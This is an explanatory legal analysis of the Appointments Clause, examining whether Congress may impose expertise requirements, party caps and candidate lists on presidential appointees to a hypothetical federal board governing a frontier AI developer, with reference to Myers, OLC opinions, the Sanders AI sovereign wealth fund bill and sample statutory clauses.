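# Qualification and Party-Balance Requirements for Presidential Appointees to a Board Running a Frontier AI Developer

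## The appointment power and the kind of board in question

Under the US Constitution, Congress creates federal offices, and the President fills the most important of them with the Senate's consent. In some of the statutes that create offices, Congress also sets qualifications for the job, such as being a citizen, being a lawyer, or having five years of management experience. Presidents have objected to such requirements since at least the 1820s, and the courts have settled only part of the dispute.

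The dispute would matter a good deal if Congress put a frontier AI developer, meaning a company or laboratory that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, under a federal board. Suppose Congress creates a board with seven seats, reserving one for a person with experience in AI safety and another for a former senior national-security official. No more than four members may belong to the same party. The President then nominates a retired executive with no technical background to the AI safety seat. Did Congress have the power to exclude that nominee?

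### How the Appointments Clause works

Under the Appointments Clause (Article II, section 2, clause 2 of the Constitution), the President nominates and, with the Senate's "Advice and Consent", appoints ambassadors, Supreme Court judges and "all other Officers of the United States" whose offices Congress establishes by law. For "such inferior Officers, as they think proper", Congress may remove the need for Senate consent and place the appointment "in the President alone, in the Courts of Law ...". The Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause* (2026) gives the text and the case law.

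For a seat on a board, the steps run in this order:

1. Congress passes a statute that creates the office and fixes its duties, term and pay.
2. The President nominates someone.
3. The Senate consents or refuses. The House has no vote.
4. The President appoints the person to whom the Senate has consented.

Congress imposes a qualification requirement at step 1, and the requirement limits the President's choice of nominee at step 2. The clause does not mention qualifications. Congress claims the power to set them on the basis of its power to create the office, and the President objects on the basis of the words that give the nomination to the President. In *Myers v. United States* (1926) the Supreme Court accepted "reasonable and relevant qualifications", provided they do not amount to legislative designation, meaning a requirement so narrow that Congress has in effect picked the appointee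 itself.

This applies only to officers of the United States, and most federal employees are not officers. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court defines an officer as someone who holds a continuing position established by law and exercises significant authority under federal law. In 1879 the Court held that a surgeon who examined pensioners whenever the Commissioner of Pensions called on him was not an officer, because his duties were occasional. A position with a fixed term still counts as continuing if the next occupant takes over the same duties.

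The Court has been vaguer about "significant authority". It has recognized the power to make rules, enforce the law and preside over adversarial hearings, but it has left the list open. Treating the board as a business arrangement might not avoid the clause, even though managing a company is not among the powers the Court has named. In 2007 the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office whose opinions state the executive branch's view of the law, rejected a similar idea, arguing that Congress could not evade the clause by hiring someone under contract to supervise the Justice Department.

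Whether an officer is principal or inferior depends on supervision, and the importance of the job does not decide it. Justia's commentary on the clause, *Appointments and Congressional Regulation of Offices*, quotes the test from *Edmond v. United States* (1997), under which an officer is inferior if Senate-confirmed officers direct and supervise the officer's work "at some level".

This section assumes that the members of an AI board are officers who need Senate confirmation. They would hold continuing seats under a statute, have final authority over what a very powerful company builds and releases, and have no superior except the President.

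### What a drafter wants and what a President resists

An expertise requirement demands knowledge or experience of a stated kind. The best-known modern example is the one Congress set for the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) after Hurricane Katrina. A Senate committee that investigated the federal response concluded that the agency's head at the time had "lacked the leadership skills that were needed for his critical position". No statute had required him to have such skills. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Qualifications for Executive Branch Positions* (2015), Congress responded in 2006 by requiring that the agency's Administrator have "a demonstrated ability in and knowledge of emergency management and homeland security", along with at least five years of executive leadership. There is a simple case for a similar requirement in an AI statute.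 Board members who cannot judge a safety evaluation for themselves have to rely on the developer's staff, whom they are supposed to oversee, to tell them what it means.

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), which Congress has not enacted, has the closest wording in an AI bill to a requirement for national-security credentials. It reserves one seat on a federal commission for "a representative of public safety or national security interests". A drafter might want such a member because the board would handle classified threat assessments and decide who gets access to models with military uses. But under this wording the member must only represent certain interests and needs no security clearance, years of service or former post, so a retired general and a fire chief could both claim to qualify.

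A party-balance rule caps the number of members from one party. The same bill has a typical one, which says that of seven commissioners, "not more than 4 shall be affiliated with the same political party". Congress has long put caps like this on regulatory boards. Unlike the other requirements, a cap makes a nominee's eligibility depend on who already holds the other seats. A cap is attractive for an AI board because members from outside the President's party would see what the developer was doing and could object from the inside if an administration tried to use the developer's models for partisan purposes.

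Presidents see the same clauses as transferring their power to Congress. James Monroe told Congress in 1822 that it had no right to restrain by law his "free selection of proper persons" for newly created offices. When George W. Bush signed the FEMA law, he complained that its requirement "rules out a large portion of those persons best qualified by experience and knowledge". He said the executive branch would read it consistently with the Appointments Clause, which left him room to ignore it. His father was blunter in 1992 about a statute that set party affiliations for the trustees of a scholarship foundation, saying he would treat the provisions as "precatory", meaning as a request. Bill Clinton objected to a limit on who could serve as US Trade Representative, especially because the job concerned foreign relations, but he agreed with its purpose and promised to follow the limit in practice.

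Presidents also have practical reasons to resist such requirements. Voters will blame the President if the board fails, and every requirement removes candidates whom the President knows and trusts. Bush's complaint about the candidate pool is also stronger for frontier AI than it was for emergency management, because much of the relevant experience is concentrated in a few companies. A statute that requires this experience but bars people with recent ties to those companies may leave few candidates.

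### Federal bodies and bills in late 2026

No federal body is known to run a frontier AI developer. At the end of October 2026, Ackerman was still urging the government to take over the companies in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). President Trump voiced support for public ownership in June, telling reporters, "You make them a partnership in this revolution," according to Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026). He was talking about giving the public a share of the money, which does not require a federal board to manage anything.

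Other proposals in Congress would leave the developers in private hands. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced in July 2026, would require them to undergo independent audits and report incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Another Obernolte bill would put the government's existing AI standards office into law, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

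Several bills would create commissions to study AI, and these do have membership terms:

- The *National AI Commission Act*, a House bill from June 2023, provides for 20 commissioners, "of whom 10 shall be appointed by each party", with one co-chair from each side. Congress Docket (2023) reproduces an official summary that lists the backgrounds from which members must come, among them technical experience in AI, civil society, and industry and workforce. It records no action on the bill after the day of its introduction.
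- A bill from Senators Mark Warner and Mike Rounds would set up an AI workforce commission of ten sitting members of Congress. The Senate majority leader and the House speaker would choose three each, and the two minority leaders two each, FedScoop reported.
- The *Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act* of July 2026 would create an advisory ethics commission with members "across the political spectrum", in the words of the Senate Commerce Committee's one-page summary (2026).

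Critics have already made complaints about the ethics commission that a drafter of an AI board should expect. One told News From The States that the people involved "need some understanding of the technology". Julian Jonker, who teaches legal studies at the Wharton School, warned that the commission could still be "fairly partisan" while one party controls the whole government.

A drafter cannot simply copy the appointment terms of these bills. The 2023 bill and the ethics commission bill place their commissions in the legislative branch, and all three bodies would investigate and advise, which Congress can do for itself. An AI board would instead exercise power over a company. The Supreme Court made this distinction in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), a case about the Federal Election Commission. The President chose two of its voting members, the Senate two and the House two, and both chambers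 had to confirm all six. According to Justia, the Court unanimously held that this violated the Appointments Clause, but allowed a commission chosen this way to keep its investigative and informative functions. A rule that each party appoints ten members would fail for the same reason if those members ran a developer.

The proposal closest to an AI board is S. 4825, the bill with the seven commissioners, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on June 18, 2026. Companies with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI would pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares, giving a federal fund half of each company. An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the shares and choose the number of company directors they entitle it to. With half the votes, the commission could block any measure that needs a majority but could not pass one alone. It would therefore share control of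 many developers, whereas an AI board would run one. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (2026), lists blocking first among the commission's purposes.

The President would appoint all seven commissioners with the Senate's consent, on these terms:

| Seat | What the bill requires | Who submits the list of candidates |
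| --- | --- | --- |
| Chair | Nothing specific | Senate majority leader |
| Vice-chair | Nothing specific | House speaker |
| Labor | Representative of labor interests | Senate majority leader, after consulting committee leaders |
| Fund management | Experience managing a pension fund, endowment or similar fund | House speaker, after consulting committee leaders |
| AI | Experience in developing, deploying or governing AI systems | Senate majority leader, after consulting committee leaders |
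| Privacy | Experience in privacy and data protection | House speaker, after consulting committee leaders |
| Security | Representative of public safety or national security interests | Senate majority leader, after consulting committee leaders |

Only one seat requires experience with AI, and experience in governance alone would satisfy that requirement. A summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* describes the seat as one for "AI safety expertise", but the bill's text for that seat does not mention safety. The bill also bars anyone whom a covered AI company employed in the previous two years, which excludes many of the people with the most current knowledge. The seat requirements and the party cap apply only to the commissioners. The bill requires only that the directors they would place on the companies' boards be "qualified individuals".

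Commissioners would serve five years, and the President could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in ...". Such for-cause protection has been in serious doubt since *Trump v. Slaughter*, which the Supreme Court decided the month Sanders introduced the bill. Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, argues for a regulator with about five members and a chair, and thinks it "unlikely (but not impossible)" that Congress could make it independent of the President. Courts may never rule on the Sanders bill's protection. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and it will lapse if it isn't enacted before that Congress ends in early January 2027.

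The lists of candidates are the bill's weakest part as a model for an AI board. The leaders of the two majorities would draw up every list, although Sanders's office describes the names as bipartisan. The leaders would have to consult the minority's senior committee members on five seats, but not on the chair or vice-chair. If one party held both chambers, its leaders would choose the candidates for its own four seats and decide which independents or members of the other party could compete for the remaining three. The bill also sets no minimum length for a list, so a leader could send the President a single name.

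According to Justia, it is "not at all clear" whether Congress may make a President choose from other people's lists, at least for offices that the President considers important. Two existing statutes use such lists. The President picks the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, after congressional leaders recommend three people, and picks the judges on the US Sentencing Commission after considering six whom the judiciary recommends. The Supreme Court has decided cases about both bodies without ruling on the lists. Unlike the Sanders bill, both statutes fix the number of names.

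## Applying the Myers test and the practice behind it

Congress can narrow a President's choice with qualifications as well as lists of candidates. The Supreme Court has come closest to a general rule on qualifications in a short passage of *Myers v. United States* (1926), a case about a postmaster's unpaid salary.

### The postmaster and the passage

In July 1917 President Woodrow Wilson reappointed Frank Myers as postmaster of Portland, Oregon, for four years. An 1876 statute required the Senate's consent both to appoint and to remove a postmaster of Myers's rank. In January 1920 the administration demanded Myers's resignation. He refused, and in February the Postmaster General removed him at the President's direction without seeking the Senate's consent. Myers sued for the rest of his salary, $8,838.71, and his estate continued the case after his death.

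The Court of Claims held that Myers had sued too late. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed but still ruled against his estate, because it found the 1876 limit on removal unconstitutional. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former President, wrote for the Court that a President may remove executive officers whom he has appointed with the Senate's consent, and that Congress cannot make their removal depend on the Senate.

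Nobody in the case disputed Myers's qualifications. Taft came to the subject because of an argument against his view of removal, which ran roughly as follows:

1. Congress has often set qualifications for offices that the President fills.
2. A qualification limits whom the President may appoint, much as the 1876 statute limited whom he could dismiss.
3. If Congress has no power to limit dismissals, it should have no power to set qualifications either, and a great many statutes would fall.

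Taft rejected the last step. He saw "no conflict" between qualifications and the President's powers, as long as the qualifications did not "so trench upon executive choice as to be, in effect, legislative designation". He quoted James Madison, who told the First Congress that legislators create an office, define its powers, limit its duration and set its pay, and that "the Legislative power ceases" there. Madison said they should have nothing to do with "designating the man to fill the office". Taft's own list of what Congress controls also included "reasonable and relevant qualifications and rules of eligibility", which Madison had left out.

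All of this is dictum, meaning that it was not needed to decide the case and does not bind later courts. Myers's estate would have lost without the passage. None of the fifteen numbered points in the summary printed at the head of the decision concerns qualifications. Scholars have attacked the passage, and *All the President's Men*, a note in the Michigan Law Review, calls it "overbroad and self-contradictory". But government lawyers still cite it when they discuss qualifications, because the Court has offered little else. Justia lists *Buckley* and *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) as later cases that restate Congress's general powers over offices, but the Court did not decide either case on the basis of a qualification.

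The passage also contains two limits, and Taft did not explain how they fit together. Whether a requirement amounts to legislative designation depends on how many people remain eligible, while its relevance depends on its connection to the job. If Congress required every member of an AI board to be left-handed, millions of people would still be eligible, so Congress would not have designated anyone, but the requirement would have nothing to do with running an AI developer. Taft's list covers only "reasonable and relevant" qualifications, so a drafter should assume a requirement must satisfy both limits.

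### Questions to ask of a draft

Taft's words give a drafter three things to check for each seat:

- Relevance: does the requirement bear on what this member will do?
- Reasonableness: does it demand an amount or kind of experience that the work calls for?
- Room for choice: how many people could the President still nominate?

Whether a qualification is relevant depends on the board's duties under the rest of the statute, so it makes sense to write those first. If the board decides when a model is safe to release, Congress can easily justify requiring experience in testing models. That requirement would be harder to justify for a board that only collected dividends and voted shares.

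Taft did not define "reasonable". At a minimum, a qualification requirement should fit how people in the field acquire their skills. A doctorate in computer science is relevant to the work of an AI board, but requiring one would exclude experienced engineers without the degree. A drafter could avoid this problem by allowing equivalent experience as a substitute.

The evidence on room for choice comes mostly from the extremes. In 1916 Congress reserved a vacancy in the Army's legal department for a civilian aged 45 to 50. The appointee also had to have served ten years as a judge of the Supreme Court of the Philippine Islands and two as an Army captain, and be proficient in Spanish and in Spanish law. The Congressional Research Service estimates that one or two people would have qualified, and doubts that such a law would survive in court. *Weiss v. United States* (1994) is at the other extreme.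 It concerned a statute allowing military officers to be assigned as judges without a second appointment. There were hundreds or perhaps thousands of candidates, and the Supreme Court saw no reason to suspect that Congress was trying to pick a particular person. Although *Weiss* concerned adding duties to an existing office rather than setting qualifications, the worry about Congress choosing the officer is the same. Taft did not say how many candidates, between these extremes, would be enough.

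Here is how the questions apply to three sample clauses for an AI board:

| Sample clause | Text | Likely result under *Myers* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing experience | "At least two members shall have five years' experience in testing the safety or security of AI systems." | Passes |
| Frontier leadership | "One member shall have led safety research at a frontier AI developer for three years, and shall not have worked for any such developer in the past two years." | Doubtful |
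| Continuity | "One member shall be a person who chaired the developer's safety committee throughout the two years before this Act." | Fails |

The testing clause is relevant to a board that approves releases, and five years is a common threshold in federal statutes. People could qualify by working at a university, company, government laboratory or auditing firm. The clause does not restrict the other five seats. Congress wrote a similar clause in 1913, when it required the Federal Reserve Board to include two members experienced in banking or finance.

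The frontier leadership clause is at least as relevant, since someone who has run safety research at such a company knows how it can go wrong. But few companies build frontier models, and only a few people at each one lead safety research. The second half of the clause excludes those who still do the work or left it within the past two years. The knowledge of those who remain is at least two years old, which in this field also makes the requirement less reasonable. Congress could defend the two-year bar as protection against conflicts of interest, and a court that read Taft literally might accept the clause because the President could still choose among several people. To reduce the risk that a court rejects the clause, a drafter could change "led" to "worked on", accept experience outside the companies, and replace the two-year bar with a duty to sell shares and stay out of certain decisions.

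The continuity clause names no one, but at most one person can satisfy it. Congress used a similar device when it abolished the three-member Federal Home Loan Bank Board, created a single Director of the Office of Thrift Supervision, and made the old board's chair the first Director. In *Olympic Federal Savings* (1990), a federal district court found that Congress had in effect appointed him. The Office of Legal Counsel's *The Constitutional Separation of Powers Between the President and Congress* (1996) endorses that conclusion. The chair of a developer's safety committee might well be the best candidate in the country, but that does not justify the clause, because the President can nominate that person without it.

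The district court in *Olympic Federal* thought Congress could have made all three members of the old board the directors of the new office, since they would have kept their existing duties. Congress could not use this exception to move a private developer's directors onto an AI board, because those directors hold no federal office.

Chartering the AI board as a corporation would not help either. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court treated the passenger railroad Amtrak as part of the government for First Amendment purposes because Congress had created it by special law to serve public objectives and the government kept permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Appointments Clause also applies to such corporations, and that Congress cannot escape the separation of powers by using the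 corporate form.

### What Congress has required since 1789

Justice Louis Brandeis dissented in *Myers*, but he agreed with Taft that Congress may set qualifications. He wrote that there was "not a word in the Constitution" that expressly let Congress limit the President's freedom in making nominations, yet Congress had done so since the founding. If the grant of executive power did not rule out limits on nomination, he saw no reason why it should rule out limits on removal. His dissent also contains the fullest early record of the qualifications Congress had required.

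The record begins with the First Congress, whose Act of September 24, 1789, required the Attorney General and the federal district attorneys to be learned in the law. This is the best single precedent for qualifications under Taft's own reasoning. He gave the First Congress's debate on removal great weight because several of that Congress's leaders had helped write the Constitution, and the same men passed the 1789 act. But any competent lawyer could meet the requirement, so it supports requiring a basic level of relevant skill and offers little support for a demand as narrow as the one in the frontier leadership clause.

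Congress repeated the requirement for the federal attorneys of one territory or new state after another, including Louisiana in 1804, Florida in 1822 and Wisconsin in 1846. From the middle of the century it also began to ask for technical knowledge:

- In 1852 it required the superintendent of public printing to be a practical printer.
- In February 1871 it wanted a fisheries commissioner with a proven scientific and practical knowledge of the fish of the coast.
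- The same month it required the supervising inspectors of steam vessels to have practical experience with steam navigation and to be competent judges of the machinery.
- In 1874 it required the District of Columbia's gas inspector to be a chemist and the assistant inspector to be a gasfitter.
- In 1891 it reserved the post of mine inspector in the territories for practical miners.

The steam law is the closest of these to an AI statute because Congress wanted the people overseeing a dangerous technology to be able to judge the machinery themselves.

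In 1926 Brandeis listed the statutes in twenty-two footnotes. Besides professional skill, Congress had imposed requirements of citizenship, residence, age, sex, race, property and "habitual temperance in the use of intoxicating liquors". It had required examinations, reserved seats for regions and industries, and limited how many members could belong to one party. Sometimes it had the President choose from other people's nominees. In 1920 it told him to choose three members of the Railroad Labor Board from six nominated by the employees, and three more from six nominated by the railroads.

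Brandeis claimed that every President had approved at least one such law and that every President had "consistently observed them". He argued that when no court has ruled otherwise, a practice this persistent should count almost as much as a judicial decision. There are good reasons to give it less weight than that:

- Many of the offices were minor or temporary, such as commissioners to a Paris exhibition, appraisers of Indian lands and student interpreters. Congress may take the appointment of inferior officers away from the President and the Senate altogether, so it has a stronger claim to set conditions for them. It has no such power over the members of an AI board.
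- A President may sign a bill in spite of a clause that he considers invalid. Taft's majority made this point about limits on removal: a signature did not prove agreement when the President had other reasons to want the law.
- Some of the requirements would now be open to other constitutional challenges. The catalogue shows that Congress once required the director of the Women's Bureau to be a woman, but not that a court would allow this today.

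In 1871, Attorney General Amos Akerman made the most careful early attempt to reconcile the two powers. Congress had just authorized new rules for hiring into the civil service. That December, President Ulysses S. Grant announced that he had adopted a commission's proposed rules, effective January 1, 1872. Akerman had to consider whether the law could limit appointments to people who had satisfied an examining board.

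Akerman conceded that the right to create an office implies a right to prescribe qualifications for it. But he argued that any office Congress creates must be filled in the way the Constitution provides, so the person with the power of appointment must keep some "scope for the judgment and will". He thought that requiring citizenship, a minimum age, or legal training for judges left enough scope. He was not prepared to condemn a board that tested candidates for diligence, scholarship, integrity and good manners, since the President could still choose among those who passed.

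Akerman's opponents had argued that if Congress could narrow the field at all, it could keep narrowing until one person was left. Akerman thought that this did not follow. He could not say where the narrowing had to stop ("I confess my inability to answer"), but he added that the difficulty of drawing a line did not prove that there was none. He did indicate where it might lie, writing that Congress could not set qualifications "unattainable by a sufficient number to afford ample room for choice". The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Statute Governing Appointment of United States Trade Representative* (1996) quoted those words 125 years later.

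Akerman's standard is stricter than Taft's. With six people eligible, Congress has not in effect designated the appointee, but few would say the President has "ample room". The frontier leadership clause could therefore satisfy Taft's standard but fail Akerman's. A drafter should aim to meet Akerman's, because the executive branch has adopted it.

Akerman's acceptance of an examining board also bears on whether an AI statute could have a panel of experts certify candidates as competent before the President chooses. The Congressional Research Service (2026), citing *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), considers that third parties may be able to help vet and select appointees if the appointing authority makes the final decision. A panel that certified everyone who met a published standard would fit this condition well, but one that certified only two people would in practice make most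 of the decision itself.

Modern statutes are more varied than the nineteenth-century ones, although most executive offices still have no qualifications at all. The Congressional Research Service's 2015 survey includes these:

| Office | What the statute requires |
| --- | --- |
| Director, Federal Housing Finance Agency | Citizenship and a "demonstrated understanding" of both financial management or oversight and capital markets; no service as an executive or director of a regulated company in the past three years |
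| Controller, Office of Federal Financial Management | Practical experience in accounting and financial systems, and extensive financial experience in large organizations |
| Archivist of the United States | Selection on professional qualifications alone, without regard to political affiliation |
| Surgeon General | Membership in the Public Health Service |
| Architectural and Transportation Barriers Compliance Board | At least seven of 25 members with disabilities |
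| Committee for Purchase From People Who Are Blind or Severely Disabled | Among other seats, one for someone "conversant with the problems incident to the employment of the blind" |

The housing agency's statute is another possible model for repairing the frontier leadership clause. It too requires expertise and bans recent ties to the industry, but the ban covers only executives and directors, so thousands of people who held lesser jobs at the regulated companies remain eligible. The archivist's statute leaves the President even more freedom, because people can disagree about which professional qualifications the job requires. That freedom makes the statute easy to defend in court, but a weak candidate could also meet its requirements easily.

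Small changes in wording can greatly change who is eligible. Congress used to require the head of the veterans' health system to be a doctor with demonstrated ability in medicine, health administration and policy, and fiscal management. In 2004, without a lawsuit forcing the change, it dropped the requirement to be a doctor and replaced "and" with "or", so that ability in one of the three areas was enough. The House committee explained that the old rule had excluded health executives with exceptional credentials.

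### How Presidents and their lawyers have answered

Brandeis knew of one early dispute, which began in 1831 when the Senate resolved that Presidents should not normally appoint a citizen of one state to an office in another. The Senate rejected several of Andrew Jackson's nominees on that ground, but rescinded the resolution after Jackson protested in 1833 that it was an "unconstitutional restraint" on his authority. Brandeis thought nobody had raised the issue before, and he noted that nobody had questioned Congress's power to impose the same rule by statute. He seems to have missed Monroe's message of 1822, which denied that power. The practice was therefore more contested than his dissent suggests, though a few protests do not outweigh more than a century of statutes.

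The modern Justice Department has not held to one position. In a 1979 opinion about age and the appointment of judges, the Office of Legal Counsel accepted that "Congress has power to prescribe qualifications for office". It said there was no settled rule for reconciling this power with the President's, and that the balance might shift with the nature of the office. For example, it said, Congress had required Presidents to appoint members of both parties to certain boards, but there was "serious question" whether it could do the same for the Cabinet. Under this approach, an AI board would probably be treated more like a regulatory commission than like the Cabinet, as long as it did not work closely with the President.

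Ten years later, the Office of Legal Counsel took a much harder line. *Common Legislative Encroachments On Executive Branch Authority* (1989) advised agency lawyers to resist ten kinds of legislation. It called qualifications for principal officers "impermissible" and gave party quotas on commissions as its example. The office reasoned that the Constitution gives Congress only one check on the choice of a principal officer, the Senate's advice and consent, and that a qualification adds another check and lets the House help create it.

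The memorandum relied on Justice Anthony Kennedy's concurring opinion in *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989), which said that Congress has "no role whatsoever" in choosing the nominee. But Kennedy wrote for only three justices, short of a majority, and the case did not involve a qualification. It concerned whether an open-government law covered the American Bar Association committee that advised the Justice Department on candidates for judgeships. The memorandum's discussion of qualifications also omits Taft's passage, which is hard to reconcile with its conclusion. The memorandum limited its objection to qualifications for principal officers, and the office accepted that Congress could choose members of bodies with purely advisory, investigative or ceremonial functions.

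The same memorandum bears on the candidate lists in the Sanders bill. The office argued that Congress unconstitutionally shares in the appointment when a President must choose from names submitted by congressional leaders. It added that anyone with authority to write a binding list exercises the kind of power that only a properly appointed officer may hold. By this reasoning, the lists would be invalid even if each contained dozens of names.

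George H. W. Bush applied the 1989 theory when he signed the scholarship foundation bill in 1992. He treated the trustees' qualifications as a nonbinding request because, he said, Congress could take part in such appointments "only through the Senate's advice and consent". The stakes were low, since few people care who sits on a scholarship board.

In May 1996, under Bill Clinton, the Office of Legal Counsel replaced the 1989 memorandum. The Office agreed with many of the earlier conclusions but cited newer Supreme Court decisions and "certain differences in approach". It more fully recognized Congress's broad power to create and define offices, but still denied that Congress could use that power to make what was, in practice, an appointment. The Office applied this limit to laws that extend the terms of sitting officers. If the President can dismiss the officer at any time, an extension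 does no harm, because the President can still choose someone else. A long extension for an officer whom the President cannot freely dismiss comes close to a reappointment by Congress.

That distinction could matter when Congress changes an AI board that already exists. The office had earlier approved a law letting members of the Sentencing Commission stay on for a limited time until their successors arrived, partly because the law treated every member alike. The office left open whether Congress could give the same right only to members from a particular party. A drafter should therefore apply any such rule to every seat. When the Justice Department published the memorandum in 2002, it warned that parts might no longer adequately state its views, so the general principles are safer to rely on than the details.

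In July 1996, eight weeks after the May memorandum, the Office of Legal Counsel dealt with a specific qualification. Clinton wanted to appoint Charlene Barshefsky as US Trade Representative. A 1995 law barred from that post anyone who had directly helped a foreign government or political party in trade talks or a trade dispute with the United States. Barshefsky had advised Canada's government on trade and represented Quebec's government in a lumber case. This was the limit Clinton had promised to follow. The office told his lawyers that it was unconstitutional and had "no legal effect".

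The opinion cited Taft's passage and referred to "the possible role of Congress in setting reasonable qualifications", a grudging concession but more than the 1989 memorandum had allowed. The office then proposed its own limit, that Congress may not rule out "a large portion of those persons best qualified by experience and knowledge". The restriction was worse because the Trade Representative deals with foreign governments and advises on policy within the Executive Office of the President.

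Taft's and Akerman's limits depended on whether enough eligible people remained, but the office's limit also depends on who is excluded. A rule could leave thousands of people eligible and still fail if it removed most of the leading experts. This test makes sense for a ban on people with certain past clients, because people with experience in trade disputes tend to have had such clients. It makes less sense for a rule requiring relevant experience, which mainly excludes people who lack it.

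Presidents have nevertheless used it that way. When George W. Bush objected to the FEMA qualifications in 2006, he borrowed the 1996 wording almost exactly, and he used it again that year for a postal reform law. Unlike his father, he did not claim that all qualifications were invalid, but he also did not explain which ones he would accept. The Congressional Research Service reports that Barack Obama issued no signing statement on the constitutionality of qualifications in his first six and a half years, but cautions that this may reflect how sparingly he used such statements rather than a change of view.

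No court ruled on the Trade Representative law in Barshefsky's case. Congress waived it for her in 1997, after supporters pointed out that she had already been the Deputy Trade Representative when the law passed. The waiver allowed Clinton to appoint her but left the law in place, and the Justice Department maintained its opinion that the law was void.

Under the 1989 position, even the testing experience clause would be invalid, since the AI board's members would be principal officers. Under the July 1996 opinion, that clause should survive, but the frontier leadership clause would be vulnerable because its two-year bar excludes many of the people who know the most about frontier models. The result could also depend on the board's other duties. A board that only runs a company is somewhat removed from the President, but one that also advises the President on AI policy or negotiates with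 foreign governments is much more like the Trade Representative. A drafter who wants strict qualifications for the board should assign those duties to someone else.

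## Testing a requirement against stricter readings after Trump v. Slaughter

Taft's passage in *Myers* lets Congress set at least some qualifications for members of an AI board. But the passage does not bind courts, and several scholars think it gives Congress too much power. The President's lawyers can now cite the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), which held that the President may dismiss the members of a regulatory commission for any reason. The case was about removal, but its reasoning could also limit Congress's power to restrict whom the President appoints.

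### Three scholarly positions

*All the President's Men* divides earlier scholars into "permissive absolutists", who accept every qualification, and "restrictive absolutists", who reject them. It then defends a position in between.

E. Garrett West took the permissive side in the Yale Law Journal in 2018, stressing Congress's power to create the office and treating nomination as a "privilege" that depends on that power. On this view, a requirement is valid even if only one person can meet it. The best argument for this view is that Congress could refuse to create an AI board at all, so a President loses nothing by receiving one with conditions attached.

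This argument would put no limit on the qualifications Congress could set. It would even let Congress name one person in the statute, which would make the President's nomination a formality. The power to withhold something also does not always include the power to attach any condition to it. For example, Congress did not have to create federal courts below the Supreme Court, but now that they exist, it cannot choose their judges.

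Hanah Metchis Volokh (2008), Eli Nachmany (2020) and a 2007 Harvard Law Review note argue for the restrictive view that Congress may not set qualifications for principal officers, whom only the President can nominate. The Office of Legal Counsel took a similar position in 1989. Volokh would still allow qualifications for inferior officers.

The best argument for a stricter reading is that the Constitution makes the Senate's consent the one check on the President's choice, and a qualification adds another. The House has a say in that second check, which also restricts later Senates. Suppose a statute requires five years' experience in testing AI systems, and ten years later the President finds an outstanding candidate who has four. Every senator might want to confirm that person, but the Senate could not lawfully do so unless the House agreed to change the statute.

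Something similar happened with a law that *All the President's Men* uses as its case study. In 1997 Congress required each state to have at least one active judge, appointed from among its residents, on the federal appeals court for its region. Hawaii's senators had proposed the rule because their state had lacked such a judge since 1984. President Clinton then nominated eleven people from other states to the court that covers Hawaii, and the Senate confirmed them all. Neither the President nor the Senate, which share the appointment power, treated the statute as an obstacle.

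Under the restrictive view, Congress could not require the Attorney General to be a lawyer, yet the First Congress required the Attorney General to be learned in the law. Volokh answers that "nobody actually defended" the early qualifications "on any principled ground". But they may have gone undefended because nobody attacked them. *All the President's Men* adds that supporters of the restrictive view have not explained how it fits with the Necessary and Proper Clause, which lets Congress pass the laws it needs to carry out federal powers.

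*All the President's Men* bases its own position on that clause. Congress's power to assign duties to the offices it creates would be a "dead letter" if the President could fill them with people who could not perform those duties. Congress may therefore require the "minimum capacities necessary" for the job, but nothing more. Many current statutes require more, and the note concludes that the President may disregard them.

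Taft's test depends on how many candidates remain eligible, whereas the minimum-capacity test depends on whether the people excluded could have done the job. A requirement that leaves 100,000 people eligible still fails the minimum-capacity test if it rules out others who would have been adequate. Under this test, Congress could bar incompetent people from an AI board, but it could not require members to be more than adequate.

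The position has two weaknesses. First, courts would have to decide how little knowledge a job requires, which is difficult for work as new as running a frontier AI developer. Second, according to the note, the President's own incentives and the Senate's scrutiny will keep officers "sufficiently qualified" without the statutes it would strike down. If those safeguards are enough, Congress hardly needs minimum-capacity rules either. Congress concluded after Hurricane Katrina that they were not enough for FEMA, and wherever they fall short, the case for allowing stronger rules improves.

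### The charge that *Myers* contradicts itself

*All the President's Men* also argues that Taft contradicted himself. Taft wrote that the President's "selection of administrative officers is essential to the execution of the laws", and concluded that the President must also be able to remove those officers. Eleven pages later he let Congress restrict the selection as long as enough candidates remained. If the power to remove follows from the power to select, it is odd that Congress may limit selection but not removal.

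The note finds a second contradiction, between Taft's test and the James Madison passage Taft quoted to support it. Madison lists what Congress decides about an office, and the list omits qualifications. Read literally, the passage ends Congress's role once it has made the listed decisions, so Congress could not set qualifications.

This is a fair criticism of Taft's use of the quotation, but it does not show that qualifications are invalid. Madison objected to Congress "designating the man", and a rule that thousands of people satisfy does not designate anyone. The literal reading would also weaken the note's own position, since Madison's list does not mention minimum capacity either.

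### How the sample clauses would fare

The three sample clauses for an AI board required, in turn, five years' experience in testing AI systems, a past job leading safety research at a frontier developer, and two years as chair of the developer's own safety committee. The three positions would probably treat them as follows:

| Sample clause | West | Volokh, Nachmany and the Harvard note | *All the President's Men* |
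| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing experience | Valid | Invalid | Valid only if the member could not do the job without it |
| Frontier leadership | Valid | Invalid | Probably invalid, since people who never led such research could do the job |
| Continuity | Valid | Invalid | Invalid, since other people could do the job |

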